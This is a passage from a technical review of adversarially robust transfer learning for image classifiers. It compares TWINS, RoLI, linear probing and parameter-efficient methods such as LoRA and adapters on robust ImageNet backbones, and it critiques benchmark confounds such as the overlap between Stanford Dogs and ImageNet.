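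| Stanford Dogs | 60.09 / 12.30 | 64.98 / 14.37 | 11.90 | 13.95 |

In the main results, TWINS raised clean accuracy by an average of 2.18 points and robust accuracy by 1.21 points, although robust accuracy fell slightly on Caltech-256 and CUB-200. In the three-run averages, the gain in robust accuracy shrank to about half a point, and the losses on Caltech-256 and CUB-200 grew to 0.96 and 1.36 points. Clean accuracy still rose on all five datasets, by an average of 2.7 points.

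The largest gain in robust accuracy, 3.26 points on CIFAR-100, also depends on the weight decay of the baseline, adversarial fine-tuning, which was 0.0001. With a weight decay of 0.001, both methods reached 26.69% robust accuracy, although TWINS still had 2.8 points higher clean accuracy. Using backbones pretrained at 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 instead of 4/255 reduced the robust gain on CIFAR-100 to about one point. TWINS seems to give better clean accuracy at roughly equal robustness, plus a small gain in robustness on some tasks.

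Combining TWINS with the TRADES loss gave similar results, with average gains of 1.46 points in clean accuracy and 0.69 in robust accuracy, though robust accuracy fell by 1.62 points on Caltech-256. On a dataset of textures, which look very unlike ImageNet photographs, TWINS reached 57.39% clean accuracy and 21.54% robust accuracy, compared with 55.96% and 21.17% for adversarial fine-tuning.

A variant updates the pretraining statistics for one epoch on attacked images from the new task before fine-tuning. In the main runs, this changed the average gains to 2.84 points in clean accuracy, which was higher than without the update, and 1.03 points in robust accuracy, which was lower. The result fits the pattern in CARTL, where statistics from the new task helped clean accuracy and pretraining statistics helped robustness. The weight λ of the frozen network's loss needed little tuning. On CIFAR-10,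 robust accuracy stayed between 48.5% and 49.8% for λ from 0.1 to 3, but at λ = 10 training failed and accuracy dropped to 10%, the level of random guessing.

To find out whether the pretraining statistics matter, Liu and colleagues replaced them in the frozen network with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every layer. Clean and robust accuracy were both lower than with normal TWINS. On some datasets, including CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs, the altered version still beat adversarial fine-tuning in clean or robust accuracy, so part of the benefit does not depend on information from pretraining. They attribute that part to the gradients. The test may exaggerate the value of the pretraining statistics, because replacing them with 0 and 1 removes their information and also puts the activations on a scale that the pretrained weights do not fit.

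### Robust overfitting

Some of the advantage of TWINS comes from avoiding robust overfitting, a general problem in adversarial training. When it occurs, further training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports robust overfitting on every dataset tested. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. In ordinary training, by contrast, accuracy on clean test images usually keeps improving or levels off.

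Rice and colleagues recommend early stopping, which means attacking a held-out set during training and keeping the network that does best on it. With early stopping, plain adversarial training was about as robust as TRADES. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the problem. Weight penalties and most kinds of data augmentation reduced it to varying degrees, but none of them alone beat early stopping.

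Fine-tuning a robust backbone produces milder robust overfitting. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, PGD-10 accuracy fell by an average of 1.6 points between the best epoch and the last with adversarial fine-tuning, and by 0.4 with TWINS. The largest drops were on the CIFAR datasets, at 2.4 and 2.9 points with adversarial fine-tuning and 0.8 and 0.5 with TWINS.

Early stopping would therefore help adversarial fine-tuning more than TWINS. At the last epoch, TWINS leads by an average of 1.8 points under PGD-10. If each method keeps its best epoch, the lead shrinks to 0.6 points, and adversarial fine-tuning is slightly ahead on Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs. TWINS gives some protection against losing robustness late in training when the number of epochs is fixed, but it offers less to a user who already attacks a validation set after every epoch.

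Robustness can also peak during clean fine-tuning for another reason. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that robustness first rises along with accuracy, then declines. It proposes that the decline occurs because the network learns non-robust features as it fits the new task. Early stopping can limit this loss too, but the user must choose between the most robust network and a later one with higher clean accuracy.

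### Layer normalization in vision transformers

Most vision transformers use layer normalization instead, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed for networks that cannot rely on large batches. It computes the mean and variance over the H values of one layer for a single input:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}a_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}(a_i-\mu)^2$$

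In a vision transformer, layer normalization computes μ and σ² separately for each image patch. It needs no running averages because the computation never involves other images. Freezing the weights and affine parameters of such a backbone therefore freezes its function, so the problem in the numerical example cannot arise. An attack can still influence the normalization by changing the values from which the layer computes μ and σ².

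TWINS does not carry over directly to layer normalization, which stores no pretraining statistics for a frozen network to use. Recording each layer's average mean and variance on ImageNet and applying them to every image would not reproduce the pretrained backbone, because it did not use fixed statistics in pretraining. Liu and colleagues suggest extending their method to transformers on the grounds that the gradient argument also holds for layer normalization, but it holds only in part. Ba and colleagues point out that normalizing the input before it reaches the weights does not cancel a rescaling of those weights. Standard vision transformer blocks normalize before applying the weights, so much of the link between weight norm and gradient norm that TWINS breaks is already absent.

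Clean fine-tuning can change the scale and shift parameters of layer normalization just as it can in batch normalization, and a larger scale amplifies perturbations in the same way. Tan, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification*, studied training only these parameters. They argue that the parameters change more when the new images differ more from the pretraining images, so they would reflect the change of dataset much as running statistics do. Their method trains the head first, then the layer-normalization parameters, and finally multiplies the learned scales by a constant. For tasks very different from pretraining and with little data, the best constant was usually above 1. They measured accuracy but not robustness to attacks, and raising the scales could well make a robust backbone easier to attack.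 Freezing the affine parameters added one to four points of robustness in CARTL's convolutional networks, but the gain for a robust transformer is unknown.

Batch normalization still matters because convolutional networks with ordinary pretraining often did best in the 2025 benchmark *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. Some newer convolutional designs, such as ConvNeXt, use layer normalization instead, so it helps to check which kind a backbone uses. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) replaces the batch's mean and variance with shrinkage estimates, which pull noisy values towards a common target, and proves that these remain more accurate than the originals under adversarial perturbations. It does not address transfer to a new task.

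The most direct comparison of normalization layers in robust transfer is for randomized smoothing, which provides a different kind of robustness. A smoothed classifier classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, which makes it possible to certify that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 length changes the answer. In *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pretrained four versions of a ResNet-152 with different normalization layers on a mixture of clean and noisy ImageNet images, then fine-tuned all the weights on clean CIFAR-10 images. Instance and group normalization, like layer normalization, compute their statistics from each image alone.

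| Normalization | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 98.3 | 12.3 |
| Instance | 97.6 | 66.3 |
| Group | 98.3 | 71.4 |
| Layer | 98.0 | 71.4 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that batch normalization used statistics from both clean and noisy images in pretraining but only from clean images in fine-tuning, so the network had to readjust and lost its robustness. They recommend avoiding batch normalization in robust transfer. With layer normalization, full fine-tuning even gave higher certified accuracy than a frozen backbone, which reached 67.3%. They did not test batch normalization with frozen running statistics, so the table may overstate its disadvantage for users who freeze them.

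However, layer normalization alone did not preserve robustness. When Qiu and colleagues pretrained only on noisy images, full fine-tuning on clean images reduced certified accuracy to 21.6%, while a frozen backbone kept 65.9%. Standard adversarial pretraining also uses only attacked images, so it is closer to this case than to pretraining on a mixture of clean and noisy images. A robust vision transformer will therefore probably lose much of its robustness when fully fine-tuned on clean images, even though it has no running statistics to disturb.

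## Training the head before the backbone

When full fine-tuning starts from a random head, the backbone's features change before the head has learned to use them. A simple remedy is to train the head alone until it works well, and then unfreeze the backbone.

### How an untrained head alters the features

For an image of class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

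$$\nabla_g L=\sum_j p_j w_j-w_y$$

where p_j is the predicted probability of class j and w_j is that class's weight vector. With 100 classes, an untrained head gives each class a probability of about 0.01. The random vectors in the sum mostly cancel out, leaving −w_y, so the first training steps push the features of class y towards w_y, a random vector unrelated to the class. After the head has been through training, p_y is close to 1 for most images. The two terms then nearly cancel, and the backbone receives large gradients only from images that the head still gets wrong.

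Large early gradients are only part of the problem. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the damage occurs even with vanishingly small training steps, and even if the head starts at zero and at first passes no gradient to the backbone. The paper studies distribution shift, where test images differ in kind from the training images, and does not cover attacks.

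The proof uses a linear model, in which a matrix B computes the features Bx and a head v turns them into the prediction v · Bx. With squared loss, the gradient for one training example is

$$\nabla_B L=2\,(v\cdot Bx-y)\,v\,x^{\top}$$

This gradient changes how B responds to the direction of x but not to directions perpendicular to it. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features along the directions in which the training data vary and leaves them unchanged in all others. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

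Suppose each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, and the correct output is twice that sum. In all the training examples, x₂ is zero. Training only the head gives it a weight of 2, which is correct for every input. If the head instead starts at zero and trains together with the feature in very small steps, the head's weight ends at about 1.25 and the feature at about 1.6x₁ + x₂, so the output is about 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. This fits the training data perfectly but is wrong for any input with a nonzero x₂.

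A head that starts at 2 leaves no error to correct, so the feature never changes. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for perfect pretrained features. The error on shifted data stays above zero throughout fine-tuning if the head starts out random, but stays at zero if the head comes from linear probing. They could not prove a similar guarantee for imperfect features, and tested those experimentally.

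### Results under distribution shift

The experiments covered ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs. The table gives average accuracies.

| Method | Test images like the training images (%) | Shifted test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

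Training the head first gave the best average on both kinds of image. On one dataset of animal photographs, it changed the features 17 to 19 times less than full fine-tuning. Early stopping worked less well. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

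Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on shifted images only when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large. With a weaker backbone, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the animal photographs, 71% to 66%.

*BIRD* ran a similar test on networks trained to resist corruptions such as noise and blur. It transferred three small architectures to new datasets using clean images, and measured accuracy on clean and corrupted images together. Training the head first raised accuracy by 1.7 to 2.9 points over full fine-tuning in the transfer from CIFAR-100 to Tiny-ImageNet. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.6 points in both transfers from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes provide less varied features. A linear probe alone did about as well as full fine-tuning in the transfer from CIFAR-100 and far worse in the two from CIFAR-10, so training the head first seems to help only if the frozen features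 already suit the new task.

The theory does not carry over directly to adversarial attacks. If an attacker in the two-number example can change each input by up to ε, the output moves by at most 4ε with the original feature and 3.25ε with the distorted one, so the distorted network is slightly harder to attack even though it is wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Training the head first also doesn't prevent later training on the clean loss from making the network rely on fragile features. Shafahi and colleagues trained the head first in their penalty experiments, and with almost no penalty the network still lost nearly all its robustness. The method is better suited to adversarial fine-tuning, where the loss penalises fragile features throughout.

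### Robust Linear Initialization

Hua and colleagues adapted the two-stage method to adversarial fine-tuning and called it Robust Linear Initialization, or RoLI:

1. Freeze the robust backbone and train a random head on attacked images.
2. Keep that head, unfreeze the backbone, and continue adversarial training.

The first stage requires a robust backbone, since training only a head cannot make an ordinary one robust.

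The main experiments used a Swin transformer adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255. Both stages used adversarial training with PGD-7 at 8/255. Hua and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and weight decay for each method and dataset, and kept the epoch with the best validation performance. The best learning rate for full fine-tuning was five times lower with RoLI than with a random head on four datasets, and ten times lower on Stanford Dogs. The search for random heads also included the fivefold lower rate but never selected it, so a lower learning rate seems to help only when the head is already trained.

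The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255. The linear probe is the network after the first stage.

| New task | Full fine-tuning, random head (%) | Adversarial linear probe (%) | Full fine-tuning with RoLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 94.18 / 60.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36 / 35.62 | 67.65 / 25.46 | 76.25 / 37.38 |
| Caltech-256 | 77.35 / 49.13 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 83.78 / 55.42 |
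| CUB-200 | 70.83 / 31.55 | 69.88 / 24.56 | 74.28 / 32.03 |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.85 / 24.79 | 91.55 / 45.45 | 91.55 / 45.57 |
| Average | 76.28 / 40.04 | 79.01 / 37.45 | 84.01 / 46.25 |

On average, RoLI raised clean accuracy by 7.7 points and robust accuracy by 6.2. The gains were smaller when the second stage trained only a small set of parameters. Under AutoAttack, average robust accuracy for full fine-tuning rose from 48.3% to 57.0%, with perturbations limited to 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on the others.

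### How much of the gain comes from one dataset

Stanford Dogs accounts for about two thirds of RoLI's average gain in both clean and robust accuracy. Without it, the average gains shrink to 3.2 points for clean accuracy and 2.6 for robust.

On Stanford Dogs, the second stage also appears to have added almost nothing. The final RoLI network and the linear probe have the same clean accuracy, and their PGD-10 results differ by 0.12 points. Under AutoAttack, they tie at both 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, both scored almost 15 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, compared with a drop of only 4.7 points for the network fine-tuned from a random head.

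The likely explanation is that early stopping selected a network close to its starting point, which the very low learning rate would have made more likely. Hua and colleagues do not report which epoch they kept. If so, the 20.8-point gain on Stanford Dogs reflects how badly full fine-tuning from a random head did there, rather than what fine-tuning the backbone added to the probe.

A stricter test compares RoLI on each dataset with the more robust of two simpler methods, the linear probe and full fine-tuning from a random head. RoLI's average gain is then 1.0 point under PGD-10 and 1.9 points under AutoAttack. These gains could partly be noise, since repeated runs of adversarial fine-tuning in the TWINS experiments varied by more than a point. Still, RoLI matched or beat both simpler methods on every dataset in clean and robust accuracy, so a user would not have to know in advance which of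 the two suits the task.

### The overlap of Stanford Dogs with ImageNet

Stanford Dogs is a poor test of transfer from ImageNet because Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues built it from photographs they downloaded from ImageNet, as they describe in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*. They used 100 images per breed for training and the remaining 8,580 for testing.

Stanford Dogs and the 1,000-class training set used for most backbones both come from ImageNet, but the full ImageNet collection is larger than that training set, so a backbone may not have trained on the Stanford Dogs test images. However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015) describes Stanford Dogs as a subset of the training set, and used a network pretrained without dog images for its own experiments on the dataset. *Attention for Fine-Grained Categorization*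 (Sermanet, Frome and Real, 2014) removed the Stanford Dogs test images and its own validation images from the pretraining data, and the clean accuracy of an ordinary network fine-tuned on Stanford Dogs fell by 3%.

A backbone adversarially pretrained on the full training set was probably trained on the Stanford Dogs test images, with adversarial perturbations and breed labels. A new linear head only has to recover distinctions that the backbone learned partly from the same photographs. This favours any method that keeps the backbone close to its pretrained state, including linear probing and gentle fine-tuning from a trained head.

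The 3% drop probably understates the advantage, because the pretraining data still contained other photographs of the same breeds. The effect may also be larger on robust accuracy than on clean accuracy, because adversarially trained networks are often much more robust on their training images than on new ones, as Rice and colleagues showed in their work on robust overfitting. On CUB-200, which also requires fine distinctions between similar animals, the linear probe was seven points less robust than full fine-tuning from a random head.

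The overlap is much smaller for the CIFAR datasets. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found ImageNet duplicates for 137 test images in CIFAR-10 and 229 in CIFAR-100, out of 10,000 in each. Removing them changed a fine-tuned network's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. RoLI's gains of about 1.7 points in robust accuracy on these datasets are therefore better evidence of transfer than its much larger gain on Stanford Dogs.

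### A replication from 2025

Zhao and Bagchi repeated RoLI on Stanford Dogs, using the same kind of robust Swin backbone and PGD-7 in both stages. Unlike Hua and colleagues, they trained separate networks for budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10 at the training budget.

| Budget | Full fine-tuning, random head (%) | Adversarial linear probe (%) | Full fine-tuning with RoLI (%) |
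|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 69.11 / 39.28 | 91.47 / 68.96 | 89.39 / 64.64 |
| 8/255 | 65.28 / 24.48 | 88.02 / 34.15 | 86.15 / 36.56 |

The results confirm that a trained head is far better than a random one on this dataset. Robust accuracy rose by 25 points at 4/255 and 12 points at 8/255. Fine-tuning the backbone after the probe added 2.4 points of robust accuracy at 8/255 but removed 4.3 at 4/255, the backbone's pretraining budget. It also lowered clean accuracy by about two points at both budgets. In this replication, fine-tuning clearly moved the network away from the probe.

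Zhao and Bagchi also trained the head with FGSM, a one-step attack, and then used PGD for the second stage. Robust accuracy was 65.73% at 4/255 and 37.35% at 8/255, slightly higher than with PGD in both stages. The first stage therefore does not seem to need a strong attack.

The two groups' linear probes differed more in robust accuracy than many of the methods they compared. With training and testing at 8/255, Zhao and Bagchi's probe had 34.15% robust accuracy under PGD-10, and Hua and colleagues' had 45.45%. The groups used different optimizers, learning-rate searches and image cropping, any of which could have contributed. The replication also has the same overlap with ImageNet, so it adds no evidence about tasks with truly new images.

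### Heads trained on clean images

Training the head on clean images (clean probing) takes less compute than training it on adversarial images (adversarial probing). The resulting head fits clean data better but can rely on feature directions that shift a lot under attack. On a frozen robust Swin backbone, clean probing on CIFAR-10 gave 90.33% clean and 21.91% robust accuracy, while adversarial probing gave 84.16% and 37.30%. On Caltech-256, clean probing gave 85.01% and 47.10%, while adversarial probing gave 81.79% and 54.47%.

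Hua and colleagues tested whether this difference remains after adversarially fine-tuning the whole network. The table again shows clean accuracy, then PGD-10 accuracy at 8/255.

| Head at the start of full fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 (%) | Caltech-256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.02 / 59.12 | 77.35 / 49.13 |
| From clean probing | 93.34 / 59.34 | 83.23 / 52.85 |
| From adversarial probing (RoLI) | 94.18 / 60.85 | 83.78 / 55.42 |

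On Caltech-256, the clean head provided most of RoLI's gain in clean accuracy and about 60% of its gain in robust accuracy, so much of the benefit came from having a trained head of any kind. But the resulting network was less robust than the adversarial linear probe alone, which had 54.47% robust accuracy with the backbone unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the clean head was hardly better than a random one.

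Another option is to compute the features of all training images once and fit the head to them by logistic regression with a standard solver. On Stanford Dogs, this head had 92.08% clean accuracy before fine-tuning, compared with 92.75% from clean probing and 91.55% from adversarial probing. After adversarial fine-tuning, models that started from the logistic regression or clean probing head were more robust than models that started from a random head, and they took little extra time to train. RoLI produced the most robust models.

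### Predicting when a linear probe is enough

The adversarial linear probe beat full fine-tuning from a random head on Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs but did much worse on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues proposed predicting which method will win from two training runs on clean images. They define the transferred accuracy A and the transferred robustness R as relative differences between linear probing (LP) and full fine-tuning (FT):

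$$A=\frac{\mathrm{acc}(LP_{clean})-\mathrm{acc}(FT_{clean})}{\mathrm{acc}(FT_{clean})},\qquad R=\frac{\mathrm{rob}(LP_{adv})-\mathrm{rob}(FT_{adv})}{\mathrm{rob}(FT_{adv})}$$

Here acc is the clean accuracy after clean training, and rob is the robust accuracy after adversarial training. A positive R means that the adversarial probe is more robust than the fully fine-tuned network. Their results for two architectures give these values:

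| Backbone and new task | Transferred accuracy A | Transferred robustness R |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | −8.4% | −36.9% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | −8.2% | −30.6% |
| Swin, Caltech-256 | −3.3% | +10.9% |
| ViT, Caltech-256 | +3.5% | +31.5% |

Across 51 models on five datasets, the correlation between A and R was 0.896. The reasoning is that a probe inherits most of its robustness from the backbone, but this helps only if the frozen features separate the new classes. If they do, a clean probe will be nearly as accurate as clean full fine-tuning. A user could therefore run both clean methods first and, if their accuracies are within a few percent, consider using adversarial probing alone.

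The correlation probably overstates how well this works. Hua and colleagues paired every full fine-tuning run with every probing run on the same dataset, so five runs of one kind and six of the other gave 30 data points for CIFAR-10. These points are not independent, and the whole plot covers only five datasets. The clean and adversarial runs in each pair also shared hyperparameters. A learning rate that ruins full fine-tuning lowers both acc(FT) and rob(FT), which raises A and R together even though the features are the same. The direction of the relationship is plausible, but five datasets are too few to set a reliable threshold.

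### Why the probe does better at smaller budgets

Clean accuracy cannot predict the effect of the perturbation budget on robustness. On Stanford Dogs, Hua and colleagues' linear probe led in AutoAttack accuracy at a budget of 4/255, the budget used to pretrain the backbone, but not at 8/255. Methods that adapt the backbone can learn some protection against the larger perturbations during fine-tuning, but a linear probe can't because it keeps the backbone frozen.

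Zhao and Bagchi's results support this explanation on more datasets, including Oxford Flowers, a small set of photographs of 102 flower types. The table gives the linear probe's PGD-10 accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy from full fine-tuning with a random initial head, for networks trained and tested at the same budget.

| New task | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 59% |
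| CIFAR-100 | 81% | 68% |
| Oxford Flowers | 91% | 86% |
| Caltech-256 | 111% | 106% |
| Stanford Dogs | 176% | 140% |

The probe did relatively better at 4/255 on all five datasets. The budget changed the margin between the two methods, but which one won depended on the task.

The ranking of methods also depends on the attack. At 8/255 on Stanford Dogs, Hua and colleagues' probe had the highest PGD-10 accuracy of all the methods with a random head, but it fell behind under AutoAttack. PGD-10 therefore overestimated the probe's robustness more than it did the others'. This may be because the loss becomes more irregular beyond the pretraining budget, which would make it harder for a ten-step attack to find the worst perturbation.

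The probe's lead at 4/255 is also less certain. Hua and colleagues trained all the networks at 8/255, which may have put methods that adapt the backbone at a disadvantage in a test at 4/255. When Zhao and Bagchi trained and tested at 4/255, their probe scored 52.8% under AutoAttack on Stanford Dogs, compared with 32.4% for full fine-tuning and 56.9% for training only the head and the backbone's bias terms.

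## Adapters, LoRA and other small updates

Freezing a robust backbone preserves its features but prevents them from adapting, while full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a compromise that trains a new head and a small set of added or selected parameters, and freezes everything else. These methods became popular with large language models because they save memory and storage. With a robust backbone, they also keep most of the adversarially pretrained weights unchanged.

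### What each method trains

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Every layer then has two blocks. The attention block mixes information between tokens, using weight matrices that turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The MLP block processes each token separately. Hua and colleagues compared four ways of adapting such a network:

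- **Adapters** are small two-layer networks placed after the MLP block of every layer. Each one shrinks the token, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to its original size and adds it to the token.
- **LoRA** adds a trainable matrix of low rank to a frozen weight matrix, here the query and value matrices.
- **Bias tuning**, also called BitFit, trains only the constants that layers add after multiplying by their weights.
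- **Visual prompt tuning** adds a few trainable tokens to the input of every layer. The image's own tokens can draw on them through attention.

For an input x and a frozen matrix W₀, LoRA computes

$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

A has r rows and B has r columns, so the rank of their product is at most r. The constant α scales the update. B usually starts at zero, so at first the layer behaves exactly as it did in the backbone.

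The table gives approximate parameter counts for ViT-B, which has 12 layers, tokens of 768 values and about 86 million parameters. The counts use Hua and colleagues' settings and exclude the head.

| Method | Trained parameters | Share of the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters (shrinking by a factor of 8) | 1,800,000 | 2.1% |
| LoRA (rank 16) | 590,000 | 0.7% |
| Bias tuning | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Prompts (10 per layer) | 92,000 | 0.1% |

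### Why a small update can do large damage

The number of trained parameters does not limit how much a layer can amplify a perturbation. The simplest LoRA update has rank one and can be written as s·uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1 and s is the update's only nonzero singular value. If an attack shifts the layer's input by d, the update changes the output shift by

$$s\,(v\cdot d)\,u$$

Suppose s is 4 and the attack shifts the input by 0.5 in the direction of v. The rank-one update then adds 2 to the output shift. A full update of the same 768 × 768 matrix, with all its singular values equal to 4, also adds at most 2, though it trains 589,824 numbers instead of 1,536.

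Low rank can even make the worst case more severe for an update of a given overall size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The rank-one update has size 4, all in one direction. A full update of the same size, spread evenly over 768 directions, has singular values of 4/√768, or about 0.14, so it can add at most 0.07 to the output shift in the example.

The direction of the update also matters. If d is perpendicular to v, the rank-one update has no effect on the perturbation. Similarly, a rank-16 update has no effect on shifts perpendicular to all 16 rows of A, and these shifts span at least 752 of the 768 dimensions. Such an update is harmless if attacks cannot push the layer's input along those rows. But clean fine-tuning trains the rows to separate the new classes, and its loss does not penalize directions that an attacker can reach.

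Changing a bias adds the same constant to a layer's output for clean and attacked inputs, so it cannot amplify a shift within that layer. But it can let a perturbation through the next nonlinear function. Suppose that function sets negative values to zero, and an attack raises a value from −1 to −0.5. Both become zero, so the perturbation disappears. If fine-tuning raises the bias by 2, the values become 1 and 1.5, and the shift of 0.5 passes through.

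When fewer parameters are trained, each one also tends to move further. In Hua and colleagues' adversarial fine-tuning with random heads, the best learning rates for LoRA were 2 to 100 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Their optimizer, AdamW, takes steps roughly proportional to the learning rate, so each LoRA parameter moved correspondingly further per step. But part of this difference was guaranteed because the search included no LoRA rates below 0.001.

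Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned robust backbones on clean images, which shows how much robustness each method preserves. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255.

| Method | Swin, CIFAR-10 (%) | Swin, Caltech-256 (%) | ViT, CIFAR-10 (%) | ViT, Caltech-256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 98.66 / 0.92 | 87.89 / 0.16 | 97.58 / 9.57 | 80.02 / 6.41 |
| Adapters | 98.68 / 4.26 | 87.35 / 3.90 | 97.65 / 8.15 | 85.59 / 9.65 |
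| LoRA | 98.49 / 13.51 | 87.24 / 1.49 | 97.80 / 21.58 | 84.85 / 6.49 |
| Bias tuning | 98.80 / 7.06 | 88.49 / 0.79 | 97.95 / 9.35 | 86.66 / 4.09 |
| Prompts | 98.39 / 14.62 | 86.61 / 11.50 | 97.51 / 10.22 | 85.27 / 8.96 |
| Linear probing | 90.33 / 21.91 | 85.01 / 47.10 | 89.57 / 19.87 | 82.85 / 32.72 |

On Caltech-256, every method that changed the features lost most of the robustness that linear probing kept. Bias tuning trained only about a thousandth of the backbone's parameters, but its robust accuracy on Swin was 0.79%, compared with 47.10% for linear probing. On ViT, bias tuning preserved less robustness than full fine-tuning. The methods that changed the features gained at most four points of clean accuracy over linear probing, too little to justify losing 23 to 47 points of robust accuracy.

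The results on CIFAR-10 are more favourable. The frozen features fit this task less well, and all four methods raised clean accuracy by about eight points. ViT was slightly more robust with LoRA than with linear probing, and its clean accuracy was much higher. LoRA may therefore be worth trying when a linear probe fits the new task badly, but it preserved almost no robustness on Caltech-256, so a user would have to attack the resulting network to check whether it is still robust.

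### Inherited and newly acquired robustness

The small updates do much better with adversarial fine-tuning, where the loss penalises updates that amplify perturbations. Hua and colleagues estimated how much robustness this training adds by taking the robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning and subtracting the robust accuracy after clean fine-tuning. The table below applies their calculation to every method, for Swin on Caltech-256. Its last column shows the results of adversarial fine-tuning from an ordinary ImageNet backbone instead.

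| Method | Robust backbone, clean / robust (%) | Share attributed to fine-tuning (%) | Ordinary backbone, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77.35 / 49.13 | 99.7 | 62.71 / 34.77 |
| Adapters | 80.24 / 52.73 | 92.6 | 41.48 / 10.27 |
| LoRA | 77.02 / 50.25 | 97.0 | 0.29 / 0.28 |
| Bias tuning | 79.50 / 52.43 | 98.5 | 1.44 / 1.44 |
| Prompts | 79.74 / 53.07 | 78.3 | 45.22 / 18.36 |
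| Linear probing | 81.79 / 54.47 | 13.5 | 25.92 / 0.60 |

The shares understate the backbone's contribution. Clean fine-tuning destroys robust features that adversarial fine-tuning would have kept, so the subtraction wrongly counts those features as a product of adversarial fine-tuning. This is clearest for LoRA, where the calculation attributes 97% of the robustness to adversarial fine-tuning, even though the same training from an ordinary backbone produced none. Even with full fine-tuning, starting from the robust backbone added 14 points.

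Small updates depend on a robust backbone because an ordinary one has many features, in all its layers, that a perturbation can reverse. Correcting them takes changes in more directions than a small update allows. When training started from ordinary weights, prompts were the most robust small update at 18.36%, about half of the 34.77% that full fine-tuning reached.

Limited capacity does not fully explain LoRA's result on Caltech-256, where the training itself failed. Clean accuracy was 0.29%, about what random guessing would give. On CIFAR-10, which has more than three times as many training images and far fewer classes, LoRA on the same ordinary Swin backbone reached 80.55% clean and 47.67% robust accuracy, only four points less robust than full fine-tuning. The update evidently has enough capacity to provide considerable robustness. With the robust backbone, LoRA's CIFAR-10 results rose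 to 90.02% clean and 56.88% robust accuracy.

### Small updates compared on robust backbones

Hua and colleagues' main comparison uses adversarial fine-tuning with randomly initialized heads. Averaged over CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, LoRA on ViT reached 50.72% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 44.15% for full fine-tuning. Prompts, bias tuning and adapters scored between 49.57% and 50.52%, and linear probing scored 42.02%. All the parameter-efficient methods also had higher clean accuracy than full fine-tuning.

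On Swin, this advantage nearly disappeared. Full fine-tuning averaged 54.13% under PGD-10, and the four methods ranged from 53.57% for LoRA to 55.23% for prompts. The TWINS experiments found variation at least this large between repeated runs.

Hua and colleagues then tested Swin on five datasets, and bias tuning had the best average. The backbone had probably seen the test images of one dataset, Stanford Dogs, in pretraining, so the table also gives averages without it. The PGD-10 budget is 8/255 on every dataset, while the AutoAttack budget is 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on the others.

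| Method | All five, clean / PGD-10 (%) | All five, AutoAttack (%) | Without Dogs, clean / PGD-10 (%) | Without Dogs, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.28 / 40.04 | 48.3 | 78.9 / 43.9 | 49.8 |
| Adapters | 77.94 / 42.43 | 51.1 | 75.4 / 42.5 | 46.8 |
| LoRA | 77.68 / 42.17 | 50.6 | 75.9 / 42.9 | 47.4 |
| Bias tuning | 79.07 / 43.74 | 52.5 | 77.0 / 44.0 | 48.8 |
| Prompts | 78.13 / 43.12 | 51.2 | 76.1 / 43.1 | 47.2 |
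| Linear probing | 79.01 / 37.45 | 44.9 | 75.9 / 35.4 | 37.8 |

The apparent advantage of small updates on Swin comes almost entirely from Stanford Dogs, the one dataset where staying close to the backbone helps. Without it, full fine-tuning has the highest clean and AutoAttack accuracy and ties with bias tuning under PGD-10.

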